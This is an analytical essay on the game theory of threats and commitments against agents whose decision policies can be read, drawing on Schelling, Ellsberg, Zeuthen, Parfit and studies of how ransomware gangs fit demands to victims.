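# Threats fitted to an agent's known limits, and the race to commit first

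## Threats, commitments and agents whose policies can be read

Game theorists have studied threats since the 1950s as a form of bargaining, in which one party says it will do damage unless another gives it something. Most of that work concerns people, firms and governments, whose intentions outsiders have to guess. A smaller and newer literature in philosophy, computer science and online forums deals with agents whose decision process others can inspect, such as a computer program with public source code. A threatener who can inspect an agent this way can work out exactly how much to demand, which can hurt the agent, but may also see that making demands is pointless and leave it alone.

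The following case is adapted from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on when threats benefit those who make them. Alice and Bob have $10,000 each. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money and would cost her $500 to press, and she says she will press it unless Bob sends her $1,000. Suppose also that a program manages Bob's finances, and one line of it sets $4,000 as the most it will pay to avoid a loss of this size. If Alice has not read the program, $1,000 is a guess. She might have got more, or she might have asked for too much and been refused. If she has read it, she asks for $4,000 and gets it.

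### Threats and warnings

A threat is an announcement that one will do something bad for both sides unless the other complies. Alice is the threatener, and Bob (or Bob's program) is the target. Alice's execution cost is the $500 she loses if she presses the button after a refusal. If pressing it cost her nothing, her announcement would be a warning, which is an announcement of something worse for the target but not for the speaker. A bank that says it will repossess a house unless the owner pays the mortgage is giving a warning, because repossession is how the bank gets its money back.

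In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) drew much the same line, though he used the word "threat" on both sides of it. He observed that someone who threatens to fight if attacked is only reporting their own incentives. The puzzling threats are those that the threatener has no incentive to carry out, either before the event or after it. His examples include threatening to bump a car that will not give way and threatening a costly strike over a few cents of wages. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) describe a threat of this kind against a business that leaves some of its decisions to an AI agent. A rival threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements about the business unless it retreats from the local market. If the business stays and the rival carries out the threat, the rival has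 spent $100 only to make the business worse off.

(The line between threats and warnings has hard cases, mostly because it depends on what each side would have done by default.)

Alice's execution cost also depends on how Bob would retaliate. Suppose Bob has a button too, one that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own, and he is certain to press it if she presses hers. *Factors of extortion scenarios* shows that Alice is then in the same position as if she had a single button that cost her $2,500 and cost Bob $11,000. Her threat would now do more damage to Bob, but it is a worse threat to make because a refusal would cost her five times as much as before.

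### Credibility and commitment

If Bob refuses, Alice can press the button and lose $500, or do nothing and lose nothing. Her best response, the choice that leaves her best off given what Bob has done, is to do nothing. If Bob can work this out in advance, he has no reason to pay. Alice's threat is not yet credible, because a threat is credible only when the target has good grounds to expect the threatener to carry it out.

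Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, listed four ways to fix this. A threatener can bind itself irrevocably, put up a forfeit that it loses if it backs down, leave the victim unsure of what would be rational, or appear irrational. Ellsberg's example of the last is Hitler, who he thought really was irrational.

A commitment is a choice of future behaviour that one cannot later revise at will. Schelling's best-known illustration is a house sale. The house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to get it for $16,000. Saying "I won't go higher" proves nothing, so the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which paying more than $16,000 means forfeiting $5,000. Paying $17,000 would now leave the buyer $2,000 worse off than walking away, and any other price above $16,000 would also mean a loss. A seller who sees the contract can take $16,000 or lose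 the sale. If the seller never learns of the bet, the buyer gives up flexibility without gaining anything. The seller also has one way out: finding the third party and offering a modest sum to cancel the bet.

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) distinguishes "soft" commitment devices from "hard" ones. The bet is soft, since it leaves open the option of paying more but attaches a penalty to it. A hard device removes an option, as when an army burns its boats so that it can't retreat. Either kind of commitment may be unconditional or depend on what others do. A program that its owner can no longer alter is also a commitment, and anyone with the source code can check it.

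When commitments are easy to make, the outcome depends heavily on their timing. Schelling imagined a culture in which the words "cross my heart" bind absolutely. If a buyer and seller there know each other's limits, the first to name a price with those words wins, and the other can only accept or refuse. But if they bargain by letter, each may sign before the other's letter arrives. If the buyer has committed to $16,000 and the seller to $19,000, neither can move and there is no sale.

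The target's concession threshold matters as much as Alice's $500. This is the largest demand the target would accept rather than suffer the threatened harm, and for Bob's program it is $4,000. The threshold need not equal the amount at stake. With Bob's $10,000 at stake, a program that simply compared losses would pay any smaller amount, while one that never pays has a threshold of zero.

A threatener who does not know the threshold has to weigh a larger demand against a larger chance of refusal. Suppose Alice has bound herself to press the button if Bob refuses, and that he refuses with probability *q*. Demanding $1,000 then earns her 1,000 × (1 − *q*) − 500 × *q* on average. This is positive as long as *q* is below two thirds, so she can profit even from threats that fail more often than they succeed. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) attributes many failed bargains to this kind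 of trade-off under uncertainty. It adds that better AI may not fix the problem by default, because the problem comes from the parties' incentives rather than a lack of skill. A threatener who has read the threshold does not face this trade-off.

### Chicken and the Ultimatum game

Two small games make these ideas easier to work through with numbers. In Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other. Each wants the other to swerve, and both lose heavily if neither does. Each cell below lists the first driver's payoff first.

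| | Second driver goes straight | Second driver swerves |
|---|---|---|
| **First driver goes straight** | −100, −100 | 5, −1 |
| **First driver swerves** | −1, 5 | 0, 0 |

The best response to a driver who goes straight is to swerve, since −1 beats −100. The best response to a driver who swerves is to go straight, since 5 beats 0. What if a driver is unsure? If the other goes straight with probability *p*, going straight is worth 5 − 105*p* on average and swerving is worth −*p*. So it pays to go straight only while *p* is below 5/104, or a little under 5%. A driver needs to be very confident that the other will yield. This is why throwing the steering wheel out of the window, in full view, is such a strong move: the other driver's *p* jumps to 1. (If both drivers do it at the same moment, both get −100.)

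Chicken also has a natural concession threshold, which is how close to disaster a driver will go. A driver who learns that the other will get no closer than two seconds from impact can plan to hold on until 1.9 seconds, and wins without risking anything, as INFORMS (2011), the operations research society, explained in a column on brinkmanship.

In the Ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum, here 10, and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. If the players meet once, care only about their own winnings and deal in whole units, the responder's best response is to accept any offer of 1 or more, since it is better than nothing. A proposer who knows this offers 1 and keeps 9, so the responder's concession threshold is 9. If the responder instead has a visible rule of rejecting every offer below 5, lower offers earn the proposer nothing,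 and the proposer does best to offer 5.

The responder's rule can also hurt the responder. If an offer of 4 does arrive, the responder has to reject it and get nothing, and the proposer loses 6. The rule is therefore itself a promise to do something bad for both sides unless the proposer complies.

### What it takes to read a policy

A policy is a rule that specifies what an agent does in each situation it might meet. An agent is inspected if others can read or accurately predict its policy before they act. They can do this in more than one way, and the method affects what a threatener can learn.

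The simplest way to read an agent's policy is to look at its source code. In an "open-source game", each player submits a program that receives the other program's code as input and then makes the player's moves. A standard setting is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) gives the example of CliqueBot, a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and otherwise defects. The players could also be language models, with prompts written by people in place of code. Such prompts sometimes leak, and *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) warns that leaked details of an agent's workflow or authorizations can make attacks on it more targeted.

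A second way is to simulate the agent by running a copy of it, presenting the copy with the threat and seeing what it does. This doesn't require understanding why the code works. If both sides try it, though, the simulations may never finish, because each program simulates the other simulating it. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes one fix, a program that cooperates with some small probability and otherwise copies what its simulated opponent does. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations eventually stops, though it can take a long time.

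A threatener can sometimes predict what an agent will do without reading its code. A kidnapper can predict fairly well how a government with a public policy of refusing ransom demands will respond. An agent known to choose whatever looks best from the present moment onward is also predictable, since it will give in to any credible enough threat when giving in is better for it than having the threat carried out.

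An agent that can read another's code may also fail to predict what it will do. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, show this with a program that reads its opponent's code and searches for a mathematical proof that the opponent will defect. If it finds a proof within a set length, it defects. Otherwise it cooperates. They match it against DefectBot, whose entire code amounts to "defect". With a limit of ten characters, the program cooperates, because no proof that short exists. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds the proof and defects. When two proof-searching programs meet, each searches for a proof about a program that is searching for a proof about it. Critch and colleagues find that some designs one would expect to cooperate actually defect, and vice versa, even when each side can see the other's code in full.

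Those are hand-built logical toys. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested how well actual AI systems can read a strategy. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, they gave language models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each one would cooperate for ten consecutive rounds against a partner that always cooperates. The most accurate model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the telltale class names, and 84% of the time when they scrambled every name in the code. The models did worse on strategies that use random numbers.

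Newer models can presumably do better. But the test was a yes-or-no question about short, human-written programs, and a threatener would find it harder to work out the exact figure at which a target stops paying. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also contrast submitted code with the weights of a neural network, which nobody can simply read through. Someone who obtained an AI agent's weights would probably have to run the agent instead, and would learn how it responds to the threats they thought to try.

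### Updateless agents

Much of the debate about refusing threats concerns updateless agents, which follow the plan they would have judged best before receiving their present information. The usual example is counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over $100 on tails. The coin comes up tails, and the predictor asks for the $100. Paying now is a loss, but before the toss the plan of paying was worth half of $10,000 minus half of $100, or $4,950 on average, so an updateless agent pays. According to LessWrong's *updateless decision theory*, agents following the two most common decision theories refuse at this point, although they would have seen the value of agreeing if asked beforehand. An agent that picks its plan before any threat arrives can also take into account that a plan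 of paying attracts threats. According to Arbital's *Updateless decision theories*, such agents therefore refuse bad offers in the Ultimatum game and resist simple forms of blackmail.

### Three open questions

Threats might persist even between two agents that can read each other perfectly. *Factors of extortion scenarios* considers this extreme case and finds no obvious solution. Perhaps the target will refuse, the threatener foresees this, and no threat is made. Or perhaps the threatener has verifiably committed to follow through, the target foresees this, and the target gives in. Both outcomes are consistent, and the basic set-up doesn't determine which one occurs.

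What can a threatener do with a policy it has read? Does refusing to give in to threats protect an agent only if would-be threateners can see that it will refuse, or is there a reason to refuse even when nobody could have known? *The Commitment Races problem* contends that the agent that commits first can largely dictate what the others do. If so, can agents avoid rushing to commit before they learn what anyone else has done?

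## How a threat is fitted to a known concession threshold

Alice asked for $4,000 because she had found that figure in Bob's program. A lecture on blackmail that Ellsberg gave in March 1959 largely explains how Bob might have arrived at it. Ellsberg modelled blackmail as a game in which the victim either resists or complies, and the threatener either accepts a refusal or punishes it. If the demand is *d* and the threatened harm is *h*, a victim who complies loses *d*, while one who resists loses nothing if the threatener backs down and *h* if it doesn't.

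Let *q* now stand for the probability, in the victim's eyes, that the threatener would punish a refusal. Resisting then costs *q* × *h* on average, so a victim that only weighs consequences complies when

*d* ≤ *q* × *h*

and the right-hand side is its concession threshold. With $10,000 at stake, Bob would write a limit of $4,000 into his program if he thought that people who make such threats go through with them 40% of the time. A program that worked out *q* afresh for each threat might pay a good deal more. If Alice could prove to it that she had bound herself to press the button, *q* would be 1 and the threshold would be the full $10,000.

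### Critical risk

Dividing both sides by *h* shows that the victim complies when *q* is at least *d*/*h*. In Ellsberg's model this ratio is the victim's critical risk, the highest chance of punishment at which it will still hold out. If Alice asks for $1,000, Bob's critical risk is 10%.

The drivers' concession threshold in Chicken was 5/104. The model assumes that players have to estimate each other's payoffs and intentions. *Perfect Deterrence* (Zagare and Kilgour, 2000) lists intelligence reports, past experience and astrology among the sources they might use.

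A threatener has a critical risk too. The essay *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, which also uses the example of Alice's button, labels the outcomes *a* if the target gives in, *b* if nothing happens and *c* if the threatener carries out the threat. The target's critical risk, calculated from the target's payoffs, is (*b* − *a*)/(*b* − *c*), which for Bob is 1,000/10,000. The threatener's critical risk, calculated from the threatener's payoffs, is (*a* − *b*)/(*a* − *c*), the highest chance of refusal at which a binding threat still breaks even. For Alice that is 1,000/1,500, or two thirds, as before.

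The Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen compared these two ratios in 1930, in a theory of who concedes in a negotiation. Each side divides what it would lose by accepting the other's offer by what it would lose in a conflict. The side with the smaller ratio concedes next, by just enough to make the other side's ratio the smaller one. Bob's ratio is 10% and Alice's is 67%, so Bob concedes. If instead Alice opens by asking for everything, Bob opens by offering nothing, and Alice is certain to press the button if talks fail, they agree on $4,750 under Zeuthen's rule. Each is then $5,250 better off than if she had pressed it.

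This depends on both sides seeing the costs of conflict in the same way. Crawford (1980), in *A Note on the Zeuthen-Harsanyi Theory of Bargaining*, showed that small differences in how they see those costs can greatly change the theory's conclusions. The side with the higher critical risk also does not always win. Zagare and Kilgour point to a later model by Robert Powell that reaches the opposite conclusion. Ellsberg thought that successful blackmail was ultimately an art, since payoffs and risks are subjective estimates. But if the target's estimates are numbers in a program that the threatener can open, the threatener can calculate much of what it would otherwise have to judge. And a threatener that can read a fixed limit and bind itself does not need to trade concessions in Zeuthen's way, because it can demand that limit and refuse to negotiate.

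### Blind and informed threats

This example uses made-up numbers to show how much a threatener gains from knowing a target's threshold. The threatener faces many targets, and the harm each would suffer is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100. The threatener has bound itself to carry out the threat after any refusal, and everyone knows this, so *q* is 1 and each target's threshold equals the harm it would suffer. The execution cost is 10.

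Suppose first that the threatener can't tell the targets apart and has to make the same demand, *d*, of all of them. Every target with a threshold below *d* refuses, which is *d* percent of them. The threatener earns, on average,

*d* × (1 − *d*/100) − 10 × *d*/100 = *d* × (90 − *d*)/100.

The threatener's average gain is highest, at 20.25, when the demand is 45. At that demand, 45% of targets refuse and suffer an average harm of 22.5, while the other 55% concede 45 each. The average loss over all targets is about 34.9. The difference between this loss and the threatener's gain, about 14.6, is waste from executed threats.

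A threatener that knows each target's threshold demands exactly that amount, or perhaps a penny less, since a target at its threshold is indifferent. Nobody refuses, so the threatener earns 50 on average and the targets lose 50. This removes the waste but leaves the targets about 15.1 worse off than before.

| What the threatener knows | Demand | Targets that refuse | Threatener earns | Targets lose | Waste |
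|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the individual target | 45 | 45% | 20.25 | 34.9 | 14.6 |
| Whether the threshold is above or below 50 | 50 or 20 | 20% | 29 | 33 | 4 |
| The exact threshold | The threshold | 0% | 50 | 50 | 0 |

In the middle row, the threatener knows only which half a target is in. It asks the upper half for 50, which all of them pay, and the lower half for 20, which 60% of them pay. Targets as a group lose slightly less than if the threatener had known nothing, because many in the lower half now face a demand they are willing to meet. So more information doesn't always hurt targets on average, although those in the upper half do pay more.

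Exact information about thresholds hurts only targets whose thresholds are above 45. A target with a threshold of 30 loses 30 either way, as harm from a blind threatener or as a payment to an informed one. A target with a threshold of 80 pays 45 to the blind threatener and 80 to the informed one.

Inspection also changes who finds it worthwhile to make threats. If the execution cost were 60 instead of 10, a blind threatener would do best to demand 20 and would earn only 4. At a cost of 100, it could not profit at all. If the informed threatener can bind itself to an act with such a high cost, it still earns 50 in both cases, because it never has to carry out the threat. A high execution cost therefore protects a target much less when others can read its threshold.

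### What ransomware gangs know about their victims

Price discrimination means charging different buyers different prices for the same thing. A cinema that gives students a discount does this by group, as in the middle row of the table. In the extreme form, a seller charges each buyer the most that buyer would pay. A fully informed threatener likewise demands the most that each target would concede.

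The best records of human extortionists trying to fit threats to their victims' limits come from ransomware gangs, which encrypt an organisation's files and demand money for the key. Early gangs had a single price. CryptoLocker, which appeared in 2013, asked every victim for $400 or €400. *We wait, because we know you* (2021), by Hack and Wu of the security firm Fox-IT, describes how later gangs varied their prices. One Chinese group offered bulk discounts, from $3,000 per computer for fewer than ten machines down to $260 per computer for 5,000 or more. Other gangs began to look at how much money the victim had.

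Hack and Wu collected more than 700 negotiations involving two gangs. Of the first gang's 681 victims, 116 paid, at an average of about $400,000. Among the 32 paying companies whose annual revenue Hack and Wu knew, the median payment was about $10,550 per million dollars of revenue for the 22 with revenue below $100 million, and about $2,200 for the ten larger ones. They conclude that the attackers knew how much victims would pay before the talks began.

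That seems too strong. The payments ranged from $363 to more than $78,000 per million dollars of revenue, and a payment shows only that the victim's threshold was at least that high. More importantly, 83% of the victims didn't pay, whereas in the illustration nobody refuses a fully informed threatener, and even the blind one gets paid 55% of the time. Some of these victims may have had thresholds close to zero because they had good backups. A gang also loses nothing by withholding a key, which makes that part of the scheme closer to a warning than a threat and means the gang can risk asking for too much.

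The chat logs show attackers using what they had learned about their victims. One told a victim that "we will not give you a discount below the amount of your insurance". Another, bargaining with a Fortune 500 company, quoted the company's revenue and estimated that restoring its servers would take about $10 million in labour alone. The gang asked for $28.75 million and got $14.4 million, although the company had said it could pay at most $2.25 million. But two other companies, each asked for $1 million, paid $350,000 and $150,000, which suggests that the attackers did not know those companies' limits in advance.

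*The Ransomware Pricing Paradox* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2025) has better data on who paid. It covers 481 attacks on organisations from 2019 to the start of 2023, drawn from the files of the Dutch police and an incident-response firm (a company that helps victims recover). The victim paid in 119 of these cases. The paper also analyses 237 negotiation transcripts from 23 gangs. None of the 43 victims who exchanged ten messages or fewer with the attackers paid. Among the 22 who exchanged more than a hundred, about 45% paid, and 86% got a discount, typically of around two thirds.

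A gang that knew the threshold wouldn't need a hundred messages to find it. These gangs look more like sellers who start high and come down until the buyer agrees. LockBit 3.0, which barely moved on price, got paid in 6.7% of its negotiations, while Akira, Conti and REvil gave larger discounts and got paid in about a third of theirs. Conti is an especially useful case because it did do research: according to *Ransomware Negotiation* (2025), the security firm Team Cymru found that its attackers often used public information to judge a victim's finances and adjusted their demands to match. It still came down by 41% on average. (The transcripts are a convenience sample, and victims who keep talking may be the ones who were more inclined to pay from the start.)

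Insurance is where the evidence for fitted demands is strongest. Meurs and colleagues found that insured victims got smaller discounts, as did victims with higher revenue, but found no evidence that insured victims were more likely to pay. University of Twente's *UT maps decision making processes of victims of ransomware* reports a related analysis of 481 Dutch attacks, in which insured victims paid up to 2.8 times as much, but no more often. Meurs told Computer Weekly that criminals often search a victim's network for its insurance policy and set their demands accordingly. (Computer Weekly also reports that insured companies pay 2.7 times more often. That conflicts with the university's account and with The Record's *Who pays, and why*, both of which link insurance to larger payments.)

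Insured victims paid more than uninsured ones but refused at the same rate, as one would expect if gangs read the policies and raised their demands to match. The higher payments could also arise because a company whose insurer will cover the ransom has less reason to haggle, whether or not the gang knows about the policy. The Dutch data record whether a victim had insurance but not whether the attackers knew, so they can't separate the two explanations. That would require comparing similar insured victims whose policies the attackers had and hadn't found.

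Revenue seems to affect ransoms less than the gangs' talk suggests. Help Net Security's *What makes ransomware victims less likely to pay up?* quotes an estimate by Meurs and his co-authors that each 1% of extra revenue comes with a 0.12% higher ransom. At that rate, a company with ten times the revenue would pay only about a third more. In Help Net Security's *Ransomware negotiation tactics have turned into a business process*, Dave Ross of the security firm Intel 471 puts typical demands at roughly 1% to 5% of annual revenue. That may well be true of opening demands, but what victims finally pay rises much more slowly with revenue.

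### Fitting more than the amount

A threatener who can read a target's policy can also choose to threaten the harm that the target would pay most to prevent. Suppose Bob's program would pay up to $4,000 to save his $10,000, but up to $6,000 to keep his letters private. Alice can get more by threatening to publish the letters, even if Bob would mind losing the money more. She can also ignore which threat would be worse for her to carry out, as long as she can commit to either, because she expects Bob's program to pay.

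Ransomware gangs began copying files before encrypting them so that they could also threaten to publish them. Help Net Security quotes estimates that ransoms are 4.4 times as large when data is stolen, though this may be partly because gangs steal data where there is more worth stealing. Some gangs now charge separately for decrypting files and deleting the stolen copies. eSecurity Planet's *Ransomware Negotiations Mirror Aggressive Sales Tactics* reports that 21.6% of attackers in one study offered decryption on its own and 16.7% offered deletion of the stolen data as a paid extra. With separate prices, a victim who has good backups and doesn't need the decryption key can still pay for deletion.

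The threatener can also fit its proof of commitment to the target. Zagare and Kilgour distinguish tactics that change what the other side stands to gain or lose from tactics that change its estimate of whether its opponent will stand firm. In the formula, the first kind changes *d* or *h* and the second changes *q*. Suppose Bob's program takes an angry email to mean a 10% chance of punishment and a signed contract with a forfeit to mean certain punishment. Its threshold is then $1,000 for the email and $10,000 for the contract, so Alice, who has read the program, gets a contract.

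A deadline works because thresholds change over time. A company that doesn't yet know whether its backups still work may be willing to pay a lot, but two days later it may have found that they do and have no reason to pay anything. Meurs and colleagues found that victims with fully recoverable backups were much less likely to negotiate or to pay. An attacker therefore benefits from a deadline that falls before the victim has finished checking. Hack and Wu advise companies to train staff not to click the link in a ransom note, because one of the gangs they studied started the clock only when someone clicked it.

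These deadlines are often bluffs. The same gang threatened to double its price when time ran out, but was willing to extend the timer in almost every case where talks were continuing. Ross says that gangs move deadlines according to how the victim responds, and eSecurity Planet reports that some charge a fee for an extension. A threatener that knew exactly how long a program takes to check its backups wouldn't need to bargain over the timer. It could set the deadline an hour before the check would finish and commit to it.

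The rule *d* ≤ *q* × *h* treats each threat as though it were the last, which leaves a target open to repeated demands. A program that applies a $4,000 limit to every threat and keeps no record of past payments will pay $12,000 over three demands to avoid a single $10,000 loss. A more careful target allows for the chance, *r*, that it will pay and suffer the harm anyway, which lowers its threshold to (*q* − *r*) × *h*. If it is certain of punishment for refusing but sees a 20% chance that paying won't help, it will pay at most $8,000 to avoid a $10,000 loss.

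A threatener that expects to deal with many victims has a reason to keep its word, because breaking it would damage its reputation. Of the 119 paying victims in Meurs and colleagues' study, at least nine (7.6%) faced further demands afterwards, and three never received a key. One company paid €10,000, and the attackers then claimed the price was per server and demanded about €1.3 million more. The company refused and spent between €2.5 million and €3.5 million on recovery. Another paid €6,000, then €4,500 more, and got its files back. A third received only one of three keys, but got the other two without paying more by pointing out that withholding them would hurt the gang's reputation. (The researchers altered the sums slightly to protect the victims' identities.) Reputation is a weaker restraint on a threatener that expects to deal with only one target.

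### Hiding or blurring the threshold

Hack and Wu advise victims not to mention that they have insurance, and preferably not to keep documents about it on any server an attacker might reach. In the illustration, a target with a threshold of 80 that keeps it secret pays 45 instead of 80. A target with a threshold of 30 is no better off with secrecy, because it keeps its money but suffers the harm. If every target keeps its threshold secret, the threatener carries out 45% of its threats instead of none, and the harm may reach people who had no part in the bargaining, such as customers whose records a gang publishes.

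A target may benefit from hiding its threshold even partly. Suppose the threatener knows only that the threshold is somewhere between 70 and 80, with every value equally likely. If it asks for 70, it is sure to get it. If it asks for 71, it gains 1 more nine times out of ten, but otherwise it loses the 70 and bears the execution cost of 10. It therefore does better to ask for 70. The target concedes 5 less on average than if the threatener knew the threshold exactly, and the threatener never has to carry out the threat.

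With a much wider range, the threatener starts to gamble. If thresholds are evenly spread, this happens once the width of the range exceeds its lowest value plus the execution cost. The threatener still plays safe with a range of 50 to 100, but not with a range of 0 to 50. Targets with high thresholds can therefore blur them more widely before the threatener gambles, and they also have the most to lose if their thresholds are easy to infer.

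An agent whose code can be inspected would probably find it harder to keep its threshold uncertain. It would have to make its limit depend on something the threatener can't read, such as a bank balance or a figure in a sealed file, or decide at random whether to give in, so that even a threatener who has read the rule can't be sure of being paid. A threatener may also learn the limit by making offers and watching the replies, as the gangs do.

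A target's limit is harder to keep secret when other targets reveal theirs. Hack and Wu found that one of the most effective things a victim can do is convince the attackers that it can't afford the ransom. One company reduced a $12 million demand to $1.5 million this way. In the illustration, a target in the lower half loses 16 on average if it can prove that it is there, and 24.75 if the threatener knows nothing. Targets in the lower half therefore have good reason to provide proof. Once they do, the threatener can assume that any target that doesn't is in the upper half, and will ask it for 50 instead of 45.

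A target that would refuse every demand, no matter how large the threatened harm, has even more reason to let a threatener read its policy, as long as the threatener reads it before committing to anything.

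## Whether refusing threats works only if the refusal can be seen

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit examined what happens when threateners and refusers can see each other clearly. His characters are people who can't lie, but the reasoning applies equally well to programs with public code. Parfit explains how a visible policy of refusal can protect someone, and he includes a case in which someone dies because they adopted that policy.

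### Parfit's threat-fulfillers and threat-ignorers

Parfit supposes that everyone is transparent, meaning that nobody can deceive anyone else, perhaps because accurate lie detectors have become cheap. He also supposes that people are never self-denying, meaning that they never do what they believe will be worse for themselves. Such people can't make credible threats, for the same reason that Alice couldn't at first.

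Suppose one person now becomes a threat-fulfiller, who always carries out threats, even at a loss. The fulfiller is otherwise still never self-denying, and so makes a threat only when it looks profitable. Because the fulfiller is transparent, everyone believes the threats. Some threats may be purely defensive. But if the fulfiller and another person share the gains from working together, the fulfiller can threaten to stop unless given the largest share, and the other will agree. At the extreme, the fulfiller can threaten to destroy everyone, themselves included, unless the others become slaves.

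Parfit's answer is to become a threat-ignorer, someone who always ignores threats, even when this is worse for them. A fulfiller who can see this disposition has no reason to make a threat, because the ignorer would refuse. The reliability that made the fulfiller's threats powerful would then require carrying out the threat at a loss.

Parfit illustrates this with a case called "My Slavery". Two transparent people share a desert island. One becomes a threat-fulfiller and has a bomb that could blow up the island. By threatening to set it off, the owner of the bomb forces the other to work as a slave. Killing the owner wouldn't help, because the bomb explodes unless the owner regularly dials a secret number. The only limit on the owner's demands is that the slave's life must stay worth living, since below that point giving in would no longer be better than dying. (In the terms used for Bob's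 program, the owner is demanding the slave's full concession threshold.)

The slave can escape by visibly becoming a threat-ignorer. There is a small risk that the owner will make a new threat anyway, but this would clearly be bad for the owner, and the slave has a great deal to gain. Parfit therefore thinks it is rational for the slave to change, even if the change requires coming to believe that ignoring threats is always rational. (He adds that the owner has foolishly not threatened in advance to disregard such a change. Threateners who commit before they read a target's policy are a harder problem.)

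In the sequel, "How I End My Slavery", the owner by bad luck briefly forgets that the slave has changed and repeats the usual threat to get a coconut. The former slave knows the owner will carry it out but refuses anyway, and the bomb kills them both.

### Is it rational to refuse when refusing is a disaster?

Parfit thinks it was rational to become a threat-ignorer, because the change of disposition was a good gamble. But he thinks it was irrational to ignore the threat about the coconut, because refusing was disastrous for the person who did it and better for no one. He calls such a person "rationally irrational" because they act irrationally on a belief they had good reason to acquire.

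Parfit used this case in an argument about morality. Some philosophers had argued that transparent people would, out of self-interest, make themselves believe that keeping costly promises is rational, and that this belief must therefore be right. Parfit replied that if rationality is just self-interest, the belief is false, because keeping such a promise is against one's interests. If rationality is something else, he argued, the self-interest theory is wrong and can't support the belief. He compared this to a false theory that tells people to make themselves believe the Earth is flat, which would be no evidence that it is flat.

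The philosopher David Gauthier defended the opposite view, that the reasons for adopting a disposition carry over to the acts that express it. Someone who was right to become a refuser is therefore also right to refuse when threatened. A person who judged each act separately by its future consequences could not really have the disposition, and would miss out on its benefits. Gauthier later narrowed this view, holding that an agent should stick to a plan only if it can still expect to do better by continuing than if it had never adopted the plan. The refusal over the coconut seems to fail that test too, since a slave who had never become a refuser would still be alive.

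Someone writing a program to look after Bob's money doesn't have to settle this dispute. If threateners can read the program, both philosophers' arguments favour writing one that refuses, and it will refuse whether or not the refusal counts as rational. The dispute matters more for an agent that can reconsider its policy when a threat arrives. If such an agent accepts Parfit's verdict about the coconut, it will give in at the last moment, and a threatener who can predict this has no reason to treat it as a refuser.

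In another of Parfit's cases, which he credits to Schelling, an agent protects itself by becoming visibly irrational. A robber tells a man to open the safe holding his gold within five minutes or see his children shot one by one. The police are at least fifteen minutes away. If the man hands over the gold, the robber will probably kill the whole family anyway to stop them from identifying his car. The man swallows a drug that makes him briefly insane. He tells the robber that he loves his children, "so please kill them", and when the robber tortures him, he asks the robber to continue. Threats are now useless, and the robber's best option is to flee.

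The drug works because the robber can see its effects. If the man had become just as indifferent to threats but still seemed normal, the robber would have had no reason to stop. A good actor might have been just as safe without the drug.

### How sure a threatener has to be

Parfit's islanders can see each other's dispositions perfectly. To find how certain of refusal a threatener must be before it is deterred, let *d* be the value of what it demands, *c* what it would lose by carrying out the threat, and *r* the probability it assigns to the target refusing. A binding threat breaks even when *r* equals *d*/(*d* + *c*), the threatener's critical risk. A refuser is safe only if *r* is higher than that.

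In the earlier illustration, where the demand is 45 and the execution cost is 10, the threatener must be about 82% sure of refusal (45/55) to be deterred. Alice must be two-thirds sure that Bob would refuse a demand for $1,000, but 89% sure if she demands $4,000. So a reputation for refusing that prevents small demands may not prevent large ones. If carrying out a threat costs the threatener nothing, only certainty of refusal will deter them.

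Suppose 10% of targets refuse every demand, the rest would all concede 45, and the threatener can't tell them apart. Since 10% is far below 82%, the threatener threatens everyone and earns 39.5 per target on average. If the threatened harm is 60, a refuser that can't be identified loses 60, which is 15 more than if it had conceded.

Even when a threatener can't tell who will refuse, refusers protect each other if there are enough of them. Once more than 82% of targets refuse, threats stop being profitable and the threatener leaves everyone alone, including those who would concede. But among a thousand targets, one extra refuser raises the chance that a threat is refused by only a tenth of a percentage point, so each target would rather leave the refusing to others.

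### How accurate an inspection has to be

Suppose the threatener can inspect each target, and the inspection is right 95% of the time for both refusers and conceders. Of 1,000 targets, 100 are refusers, and the inspection flags 95 of them. It also wrongly flags 45 of the 900 conceders. Refusers therefore make up 95 of the 140 flagged targets, or 68%. This is still below the break-even share of 82%, so the threatener threatens the flagged targets too, earning about 7.7 from each on average, and the inspection protects none of the refusers.

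If the inspection is right 99% of the time, it flags 99 refusers and nine conceders. A flagged target is then 92% likely to be a refuser. The threatener would lose about 5.4 on average by threatening a flagged target, so it leaves them all alone. It stops threatening them once accuracy reaches about 97.6%, though this threshold depends heavily on how common refusers are.

| Share of targets that refuse | Accuracy above which the threatener leaves flagged targets alone |
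|---|---|
| 1% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 97.6% |
| 30% | 91.3% |
| 50% | 81.8% |

The first few refusers in a population have the hardest time, because threateners will attribute most signs of refusal to error and will usually be right.

An inspection that misses a refuser harms only that refuser, but wrongly flagging a conceder as a refuser weakens the protection of everyone flagged. An inspection that identified only half of all refusers would fully protect that half if it never flagged a conceder.

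### Conceders who pass themselves off as refusers

A target does best by looking like a refuser, so that few threats arrive, and giving in if one arrives anyway. Conceders therefore have a reason to pass as refusers. Parfit noticed the same temptation with promises, where it may be best to appear trustworthy and break promises in secret. This is why he assumed that nobody could deceive anyone.

A few imitators can be enough to expose real refusers to threats again. With the 99% inspection, the threatener spares 99 refusers and nine conceders. If another 14 conceders learn to pass as refusers, real refusers make up only 99 of the 122 flagged targets, or about 81%, which is just low enough for the threatener to start threatening all of them again. The real refusers then suffer the full harm, which is worse than the payment the imitators make to avoid it.

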